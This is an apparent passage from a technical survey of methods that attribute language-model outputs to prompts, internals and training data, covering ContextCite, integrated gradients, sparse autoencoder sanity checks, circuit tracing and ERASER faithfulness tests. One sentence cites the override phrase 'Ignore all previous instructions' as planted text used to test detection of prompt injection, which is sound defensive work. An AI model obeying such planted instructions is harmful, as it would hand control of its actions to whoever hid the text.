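After each ablation, the explainer feeds the original answer back in and records the probability the model gives each of its tokens, instead of having the model write a new answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the result over the tokens. The method requires an interface that reports token probabilities for text the user supplies, but many chat interfaces report them only for text the model has just written.

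Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt linear surrogates to this target. Their method finds the passages of a prompt that led the model to write a given statement:

1. Split the supplied documents into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of zeros and ones, so that each source has an even chance of staying in. Delete the sources marked 0.
3. Compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, because a linear formula can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1.
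4. Repeat this $n$ times, then choose the scores $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The last term is a penalty that sets most scores to zero, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sources. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 99 runs. An ordinary regression could not work with 32 measurements and 99 unknowns, because infinitely many sets of scores would fit perfectly. The penalty also pulls the remaining scores towards zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adapts the method to single tokens, uses a penalty setting of 0.01. With that setting, "not" in "not bad" would score 0.96 instead of 1.

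Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summarisation and question answering with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured the fall in log-probability. They also checked whether the summed scores ranked random deletions in the right order. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. The ranking test favours ContextCite over leave-one-out because ContextCite is fitted to the same kind of random deletions, while leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing one source from the full text.

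ContextCite looks for the source that caused a model to make a statement, while the citations that chatbots print point to a source that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, ContextCite can find the misread sentence even though no source supports the statement. It can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In tests with planted text such as "Ignore all previous instructions", ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

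ContextCite can miss a source if the answer repeats it, because it scores each sentence of an answer with the earlier sentences left in place. Suppose a chatbot reads the film review and writes, "The reviewer calls it not bad. You would probably enjoy it." If the explainer deletes "not bad" from the review, the phrase is still in the first sentence of the answer, so the second sentence may remain just as probable and the review may score close to zero.

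ContextCite deletes text, while other methods insert a blank, and either can give the model input unlike anything in its training. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids both by comparing the answer's probability under the real prompt with its probability when one position could hold any token in the vocabulary. When the word at that position is "bad", the comparison would include "not good", "not funny" and every other continuation. The calculation uses only next-token probabilities, but an interface that reports just the 20 most probable tokens would not supply all of them.

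### Gradients and relevance propagation

An explainer with access to the model's internals can score every token at once. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding $x_i$, and the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial x_i$ measures how the logit responds to tiny changes in those numbers. Saliency methods use the size of the gradient as the score, which shows how sensitive the logit is to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers it. Input×gradient, another common score, multiplies the gradient by the embedding and so keeps the sign. Either score takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is.

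To apply this to "not bad", suppose the explainer can fade each word in gradually, from 0 for a blank to 1 for the full word, and the logit is $\ell = -z_n - 2z_b + 4z_n z_b$ for values in between. With both words fully present, the slope is $-1 + 4 = 3$ for "not" and $-2 + 4 = 2$ for "bad". These equal the leave-one-out scores because the logit changes linearly with each word when the other is held fixed. In a real model, the change is usually nonlinear. If the logit has levelled off, the slope can be near zero even though deleting the word would change the logit a lot.

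Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), deals with levelling off by averaging the slope along a path. The explainer fades in all words together, from a baseline $x'$ to the real text $x$, and computes

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell\bigl(x' + a(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

For "not", the slope along the path is $-1 + 4a$, which averages 1. For "bad", it is $-2 + 4a$, which averages 0. The scores again add up to the total change of 1, as they do for integrated gradients in general. A reader can misinterpret the zero for "bad" in the same way as before. In practice, the software approximates the integral in steps, and each step needs its own gradient. The steps also pass through half-faded words, which don't correspond to any text the model has ever received.

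Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the logit and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share, or relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

$a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the input to neuron $j$. If a neuron with relevance 6 received inputs of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the tokens. The calculation takes about as much computation as one gradient.

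Transformers complicate this because they multiply signals together, for example an attention weight and the information it lets through. The proportional rule says how to divide a sum but not a product. AttnLRP, a version for transformers by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), splits the relevance of such a product evenly. Some earlier rules treat the attention weight as a constant and assign all the relevance to the other factor. If a model computed the interaction in "not bad" as a product, an even split would give each word 2 of the 4 points, for final scores of 1 and 0. If "not" acted through the attention weight and the rule held that weight constant, "bad" would receive all 4 points, for final scores of −1 and 2, which also add up to 1. The method therefore describes how the logit came about under a chosen rule, and a user who wants to predict the effect of deleting a word still has to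 test the deletion.

For generated text, gradient methods usually explain one next-token logit at a time and combine the results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes one such method, Grad-ELLM. At each step, it weights the information that attention takes from a token by the gradient, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the results across layers. Grad-ELLM did well in tests that removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best in tests of whether those words were enough to reproduce the output. Because Grad-ELLM sets negative values to zero, its scores also cannot show when a word made the output less likely.

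Speed matters most for long prompts. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), for example, uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a long task description influence the algorithms a language model writes.

The table compares the methods on the "not bad" example. The surrogate weights all four versions equally, and the gradient methods assume the smooth formula.

| Method | Access | Model runs for $d$ parts | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" | What a score states |
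|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Token probabilities | $d + 1$ | 3 | 2 | How far the logit falls if this part alone goes |
| Shapley values | Token probabilities | $2^d$, or fewer with sampling | 1 | 0 | The part's average contribution over all orders |
| Linear surrogate | Token probabilities | As many as the explainer chooses | 1 | 0 | The part's average effect in random deletions, as far as the formula fits |
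| Input×gradient | Gradients | One forward, one backward | 3 | 2 | The effect of a tiny change, scaled up to the whole word |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | One forward and one backward per step | 1 | 0 | The average slope between the baseline and the text |
| Relevance propagation, even split | Weights and activations | One forward, one backward | 1 | 0 | The part's share of the logit under the chosen rule |

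### Models that return only text

For single-word answers, the explainer can still estimate the score by running the model repeatedly and counting its answers. A sentiment logit of 1 means the model answers "positive" about 73% of the time, and a logit of −1 means about 27%. With 100 runs of each version of the input, the leave-one-out score of 2 for "bad" would be accurate to within about 0.6.

Counting doesn't work for longer answers, because a model may never write the same paragraph twice. Explainers instead compare the answers before and after an ablation, and use their similarity in place of the log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several similarity measures and found that BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a small language model's representations of them in context, gave attributions closest to those from log-probabilities. They still recommend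 log-probabilities where available, because attributions based on them held up best when judged by the other measures.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which attributions better explained how a model had produced a summary. Significantly more chose the attributions based on BERTScore. The researchers suggest that having access only to a model's text may sometimes lose nothing, but the survey is evidence of how plausible the attributions seem to people, not of how faithfully they reflect what the model did.

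The log-probability of an answer can drop even if the model would give the same advice in different words. A score based on a good similarity measure is unaffected by such rewording, but a poor measure may rate "I recommend the film" and "I don't recommend the film" as nearly the same. In either case, the score also depends on the second model used to measure similarity.

Another difficulty is chance. Two answers to the same prompt differ anyway, so a difference after an ablation may mean nothing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this with a statistical test. They replace a token with one of its nearest neighbours, a token with a similar embedding, and sample a set of answers $Y$ to the original prompt and a set $Y'$ to the altered one. They then compute

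$$E = 2\,\bar{d}(Y, Y') - \bar{d}(Y, Y) - \bar{d}(Y', Y'),$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance in meaning between answers from the two sets in brackets. If the replacement makes no difference, $E$ is close to zero. The method repeats this for several neighbours and averages the results into one score and one p-value per token. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the token made none. In one illustration, a request for legal advice, the answers depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

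The method needs no probabilities but many answers. With three neighbours per token and 20 answers per version, a 50-token prompt takes 3,020 answers. An average of p-values is also not generally a valid p-value, so it is safer to use the average to rank tokens than to prove that one matters. The result also depends on the neighbours. "Terrible" and "good" could both be near neighbours of "bad", since the three words occur in similar contexts, but "not terrible" and "not good" would have quite different effects on a film review. Rauba and colleagues offer illustrations instead of comparisons with other methods, so it is hard to tell how much better their method is than simpler ones.

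Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, try to avoid repeated calls to the model. They collect a closed model's answers to many prompts and train a network to tell real pairs of prompt and answer from mismatched ones. They then use this network to train a second one, which picks the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the answer. Training takes 20,000 calls to the closed model, and each attribution after that takes none. Their version of LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt, so their method uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. Compared with a surrogate that makes ten calls per sentence, on prompts of 15 sentences, it would use fewer after about 133 prompts.

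Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. If a sentence in the prompt gives a politician's year of birth and the model writes a biography that includes it, the trained network would probably attribute the year to that sentence, even if the model had already learned the year and would have written it anyway. An ablation would show that the sentence made no difference.

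### Rationales that the model is prompted to give

The easiest method is to prompt the model for an explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of request. The model can list the words that mattered, redact them, or write a counterfactual, an edited text that would have led it to a different answer. A counterfactual passes if the model's answer changes when it is given the edited text. For example, if the model proposes deleting "not" from "not bad" and the logit falls from 1 to −2, the answer changes and the explanation passes. Passing shows that the edit changes the answer, but not that the model used information about its own workings to find it, since anyone who knows English could have suggested the same edit.

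Two studies from 2024, using models that are now old and mostly small, compared prompted rationales with methods that use the model's internals. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models to classify film reviews and to find signs of forced labour in news articles. They compared the words each model named as its rationale with words people had marked and with the top words from relevance propagation. On English reviews, three of the four models agreed with people moderately well, at 0.53 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relevance propagation hardly agreed with people. But when Brandl and Eberle masked the words and measured the fall in the answer's probability, neither method was consistently better, and the words people had marked did about as well. One reason was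 that relevance propagation often gave its highest scores to the instructions, such as the question, rather than the text being classified.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that such comparisons can fail simply because a model tends to give the same answer whatever its input. They asked models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, then masked the words in each rationale and counted how often the answer changed. For Llama-2 and Mistral, masking every word of both sentences changed fewer than 3% of the answers, so no choice of words could have scored well. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on the task and repeated the test with equal numbers of masked words. Masking the words that gradients picked out then changed 53% of Mistral's answers, compared with 50% for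 words that people had marked, 40% for the best prompted rationale and 33% for random words. Results on a second task, classifying medical biographies, were more mixed, but the words people marked scored higher than the prompted rationales on both tasks for every model.

Newer results suggest that prompted rationales improve as models get larger. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often propose edits to the input that change their own answers. It also finds that a prompt can make explanations more convincing but less faithful. When the prompt guided models to work from a rationale, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but changed the answer less often.

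The trained networks of Rezaee and colleagues provide another comparison, because the study also asked each model to score the sentences of its own prompt. Each model wrote a short biography from a list of facts. The test then ran the model once with only the high-scoring facts and once without them, and measured how much better the first run preserved a chosen sentence of the biography. The table gives this difference, with positive numbers better. It covers two ways of judging whether the sentence was preserved, by whether the new text implies it and by whether the new text contains a similar sentence.

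| Source of the scores | Llama-3.1-8B, implication | Gemma-2-9B, implication | Llama-3.1-8B, similarity | Gemma-2-9B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rationale | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| Trained network | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME with text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that their network does better than the models' own rationales, which holds for Llama, but under the implication measure Gemma's own rationale scored highest of the text-only methods for that model. Under the similarity measure, both models' rationales did poorly, and Llama's was barely better than a random choice. LIME was the most consistent method, but it needed 1,000 calls per prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because selecting more facts tends to preserve more of the biography,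 and the study didn't fix how many facts each method could select.

Agreement between two of a model's explanations is weaker evidence than an ablation, because both explanations could be wrong in the same way. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It checks whether the features a model rates as important are the ones it changes in its counterfactuals, and finds relatively high agreement for Claude-4.6.

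*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit prompted rationales, because a language model uses the same process to decide and to explain, so there is no separate explainer to evaluate. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's predictions worse, so a model asked to explain may respond differently than when it only answers. An explainer can reduce this problem by collecting the answer first, from a prompt that doesn't mention explanations, and asking for the rationale afterwards. The rationale then serves as a guess about which words to test, and it takes little compute to get. If the model names "not" and "bad", the explainer can fill in the table of four logits by running the original prompt three more times, with "not" blanked out, then "bad", then both.

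## How is a frozen model's output attributed to its internals and its training data?

Blanking out "not" and "bad" can show that the two words interact, but not where in the model they do. An explainer needs white-box access to locate the interaction. Most methods that attribute output to training data need that data as well.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's hidden states. To find out whether a model represents negation, a researcher would:

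1. Run the frozen model on a few thousand phrases, half of them negated, and save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer.
2. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for negated phrases and negative for the others.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new phrases.

High accuracy shows that one can decode negation from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. The same is true of the tense of words. The fit doesn't involve the later layers, which may not use the direction $w$ at all.

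To test for use, the researcher can delete the direction from the hidden state,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w,$$

and run the remaining layers on $h'$. If the sentiment logit moves, the model depended on something along that direction. If it doesn't move, the evidence is weaker, because the hidden state may carry the same information along another direction.

A model can also contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer incorrectly. A probe might, for example, find the correct diagnosis inside a model that outputs a different one. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, cites work by Basu and colleagues, who found a large gap between what models represented internally and what they output. Steering the models with various post hoc tools did not reliably close the gap.

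### Activation patching

Activation patching changes the model's activations directly, without using a classifier. Suppose a model correctly completes "Paris is in" with "France" and "Tokyo is in" with "Japan". The explainer runs both prompts and saves the activations, then reruns the Paris prompt, replacing the hidden state of "Paris" at one layer with the saved hidden state of "Tokyo" and letting the later layers run as usual.

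Let $m$ be the logit for "France" minus the logit for "Japan". The share of the difference between the prompts that the patch transfers is

$$s = \frac{m_{\text{Paris}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{Paris}} - m_{\text{Tokyo}}}.$$

If $m$ is 6 for Paris, −4 for Tokyo and −2 after the patch, then $s = 0.8$. Replacing this one hidden state moves $m$ 80% of the way from its value for Paris to its value for Tokyo.

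Patching measures the real model rather than a surrogate, so it supports a causal claim about these two prompts. The same layer may not matter for questions about rivers or questions in French. A part with $s = 0$ may still be relevant, because another part may carry the same information. A hidden state from a real run is more ordinary than a row of zeros, but a run that mixes Paris and Tokyo may still be unlike anything in training, which makes the result's validity uncertain.

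Gao and colleagues consider such interventions more faithful locally than other post hoc methods, but note that the results are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the model's overall behaviour. Patching also shows only where something happens. If a hidden state with thousands of numbers scores 0.8, the score doesn't show which of its contents mattered.

### Sparse autoencoders

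Sparse autoencoders are meant to split the hidden state into parts that people can interpret. Individual neurons don't work well as those parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up one direction $d_j$ for each active feature:

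$$x = \underbrace{\sum_j z_j d_j + b}_{\hat{x}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. In the standard version, training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, which penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity. Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model read the texts that activate the feature most and write a short description.

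If the autoencoder reads the last hidden state, the logit splits into a sum, much as in the "lion" example. Feature $j$ contributes $z_j\, d_j^\top W_y$, and the error contributes $\varepsilon^\top W_y$. To test feature $j$ at an earlier layer, the explainer subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the activation, leaves $\varepsilon$ in place and runs the rest of the model.

People usually judge the error by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activation. But an error that makes up a small share of the variance can account for a large share of a particular logit. An explanation of the "lion" logit should therefore report the error's contribution to that logit instead.

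### Sanity checks of sparse autoencoders

A good reconstruction is reassuring only if it requires the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each sample. They trained four common kinds of autoencoder on these samples, with the correct number of features and the correct level of activity.

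When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

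Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones in which they froze part at random values and trained the rest. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
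|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions confined near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as a text's sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, which resembles the patching example, the researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. They also tested how well the written descriptions predicted when a feature would be active. The confined version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

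Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests can't show that features are meaningful. That conclusion is well supported, but their claim that the random baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. The headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did as well as full training on all of them. Across models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

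The baselines are also less random than they sound, since each keeps a trained half. In the confined version, each direction can turn until its cosine with its starting point falls to 0.8. That leaves room for a component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ in any perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A confined direction can therefore still point substantially towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31, and causal editing fell only to 0.68, so the objection weakens their result but does not overturn it.

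Some of the tests could hardly have shown a difference between trained and random features. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite, and found that two of its measures should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. Poor tests may hide real differences between trained and random features, and may also make bad features look good.

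Another check is to train the autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Two explanations of the same answer could therefore name different features, even with the same model, data and method. They suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model really uses.

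Results have since improved somewhat. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that several models have a large group of stable features and a group of unstable ones, though more training does not remove the instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a change to the training method that makes separately trained autoencoders more similar. An explainer could reasonably train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur, but a feature can recur because it reflects a regularity in the text rather than because the model uses it.

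That worry has some basis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to models with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. However, the stability of features across seeds does distinguish trained models from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of stable features fell sharply when GPT-2 was replaced with a random version.

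Defenders of sparse autoencoders have mostly answered related criticisms. A forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the result on random models but attributed part of it to the automatic labelling. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, points to a paper arguing that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering. That paper responds to a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had lost. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not sparse autoencoders as an approach.

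For attribution, the most relevant test of a feature is whether it has any effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used an artificial setting where the true features were known, and examined those an autoencoder had apparently found because one of its directions closely matched the true one. Of these matches, 9% were inert in a well-trained autoencoder and up to 77% were inert in a degraded one. In the inert matches, the decoder had the right direction, but the encoder never activated it when the true feature was present.

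*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the features in real models whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a threshold. A trained autoencoder had 328 such features, and swapping in random directions cut the number to 225. A random encoder raised it to 3,040 because it activated nearly every feature. This causal count can therefore distinguish trained from random parts, but a higher count doesn't mean a better explanation. Before claiming that the "wildlife" feature contributed to an answer, an explainer should ablate it on that prompt, whatever the autoencoder's benchmark scores.

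### Circuit tracing

Features at one layer do not explain how the model got from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces the steps in between. The original model is too complex to trace directly, so the researchers trace a version with some of its parts replaced.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations it imitates the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Each feature takes its input from the hidden state at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

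The best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This makes it a poor substitute, even though the test prompts were fairly hard. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original was right but had less than 80% confidence.

They therefore build a local version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the activations fixed at their original values. The local version then reproduces the original model's output exactly, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder, because the error terms would supply whatever the transcoder missed.

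With those parts fixed, the direct effects between features become linear. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all direct paths between them. An activation of 3 and a strength of 2 contribute 6. All contributions to $t$ add up to its total input. The result is an attribution graph, with nodes for tokens, features, errors and output logits. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the software removes the least influential nodes. The default settings cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduce the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

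In one example, the prompt names an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and gives the N of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, then to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. The graph also doesn't show where errors come from, although error nodes can influence the output.

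The replacement model may also get the right answer by different steps. By the rule about copies, the graph is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the two models respond alike to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues test this by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the rough size. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the rough size but ended in 8, as 9 + 9 would. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

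Ameisen and colleagues describe the test results as generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. The tests are less demanding than a full check of agreement because, like the graphs, they hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't detect effects that depend on changes in those patterns. They also often reverse a feature's sign instead of removing the feature, which may push the model further from its usual states.

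The method has spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others, and *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library available on PyPI, computes the graphs and runs the interventions. The library requires a model that already has trained transcoders. Training them is a large job, since those for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

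### Influence functions

Features and circuits come from training, so an explainer may want to know which texts produced them. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how the output would differ if one text had been missing from the training data.

Suppose that training chose the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ texts. Removing text $m$ would shift that minimum slightly. A first-order approximation gives the resulting change in a logit $\ell$:

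$$\Delta \ell \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_m.$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on text $m$, which measures how that loss changes with each weight. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this last gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives a change in the weights, and multiplying that by the first gradient gives the change in the logit.

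For example, a model whose single weight is its prediction could be trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss. Training sets the weight to their average, 4. Here $H = 1$ and the gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula gives a predicted change of $-6/4 = -1.5$ if 10 is removed. The true change is −2, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. With a thousand numbers, the error would be about a tenth of a percent of the true change.

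Language models are a much harder case. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the minimum is unique, and neither is true of them. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Researchers add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and treat the layers as independent to get much smaller matrices. Each training text also needs its own gradient, so scoring a corpus takes roughly as much compute as training on it once more.

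Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. To save compute, they sometimes first selected candidate texts by word overlap, which can miss an influential text that shares few words with the output. Bae and colleagues had shown in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks can differ considerably from the results of retraining without the text. The estimates correspond more closely to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to fit the text less well while keeping its other predictions nearly the same.

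A user without the training data can't use the method to find sources, because they have no texts to score and no data to estimate the curvature from. Someone with the weights of gpt-oss could compute a gradient for a suspected encyclopedia article and approximate the curvature with other text, but the result would look the same whether or not OpenAI had trained on the article. An auditor of OLMo, by contrast, has the training data and everything else the method needs, except perhaps the compute.

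### Text matching and similarity search

Searching the training data for matching text takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in an OLMo answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. A match proves that the text was available during training. A long match on an unusual passage is also good evidence that the model memorised it, but if the data contains several copies, the match doesn't show which one influenced the model. A short match such as "one of the largest animals in Africa" proves very little, because the model could have put the phrase together from thousands of texts.

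Similarity search also finds paraphrases. It converts the answer and every training text into lists of numbers, then returns the training texts whose numbers are closest to the answer's. Steerling-8B retrieves training texts this way. The results depend on how the text is converted into numbers.

The training texts that best match a fact are not always the ones that most influence whether a model states it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) compared keyword search with a gradient-based method, using a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding texts that stated a given fact. But training the model for one more step on the texts retrieved by the gradient-based method raised the probability of the fact more than training it on those retrieved by keyword search. Keyword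 search is therefore more useful to a reader checking whether a claim about lions is true, and the gradient-based method to a developer who wants to know why the model makes it.

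## How can an attribution be tested when the model cannot be retrained?

Different methods often give different scores for the same text. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that nobody has the true explanation to compare the scores with. Researchers therefore test whether removing a high-scoring word changes the output, as it should if the word mattered.

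### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned this idea into two measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer to the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

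Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the explanation's top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so lower is better. In the "not bad" example, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.73 with both words present, 0.27 with only "not", and 0.12 with only "bad". An explanation that picks out "not" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.61 and a sufficiency of 0.46, which means that the model's answer depends on "not" but also requires "bad".

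The result depends on how many of the top-ranked words are used, so DeYoung and colleagues also take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They repeat the test with random scores as a baseline. On a fact-checking dataset, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.212 on average. The drop was 0.059 for gradients, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores, so attention was hardly better than chance.

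LIME did particularly well across the datasets, but it had an advantage because it computes its scores by deleting words, as the test does. Lyu and colleagues say that such tests implicitly treat one explanation method, ablation, as the truth, and they call this the tests' most fundamental assumption. They cite Ju and colleagues, who showed that the averaged test reduces to leave-one-out when there is a limit on the number of words.

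Tests of this kind are still standard. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its graph-based method won all 40 faithfulness tests, with an average improvement of 11%. The tests cover every combination of five underlying attribution methods, two measures, two models and two datasets. Both measures rely on the same assumption, that removing high-scoring text should make the original output less probable, so the 40 wins are much weaker evidence than 40 independent experiments would be.

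### Unfamiliar inputs

Tests that remove words violate the validity condition if the model handles texts with missing words badly. Suppose a classifier answers "negative" whenever a review is garbled. Almost any word deleted from a positive review would then look important, while deleting words from a negative review would seem to have no effect.

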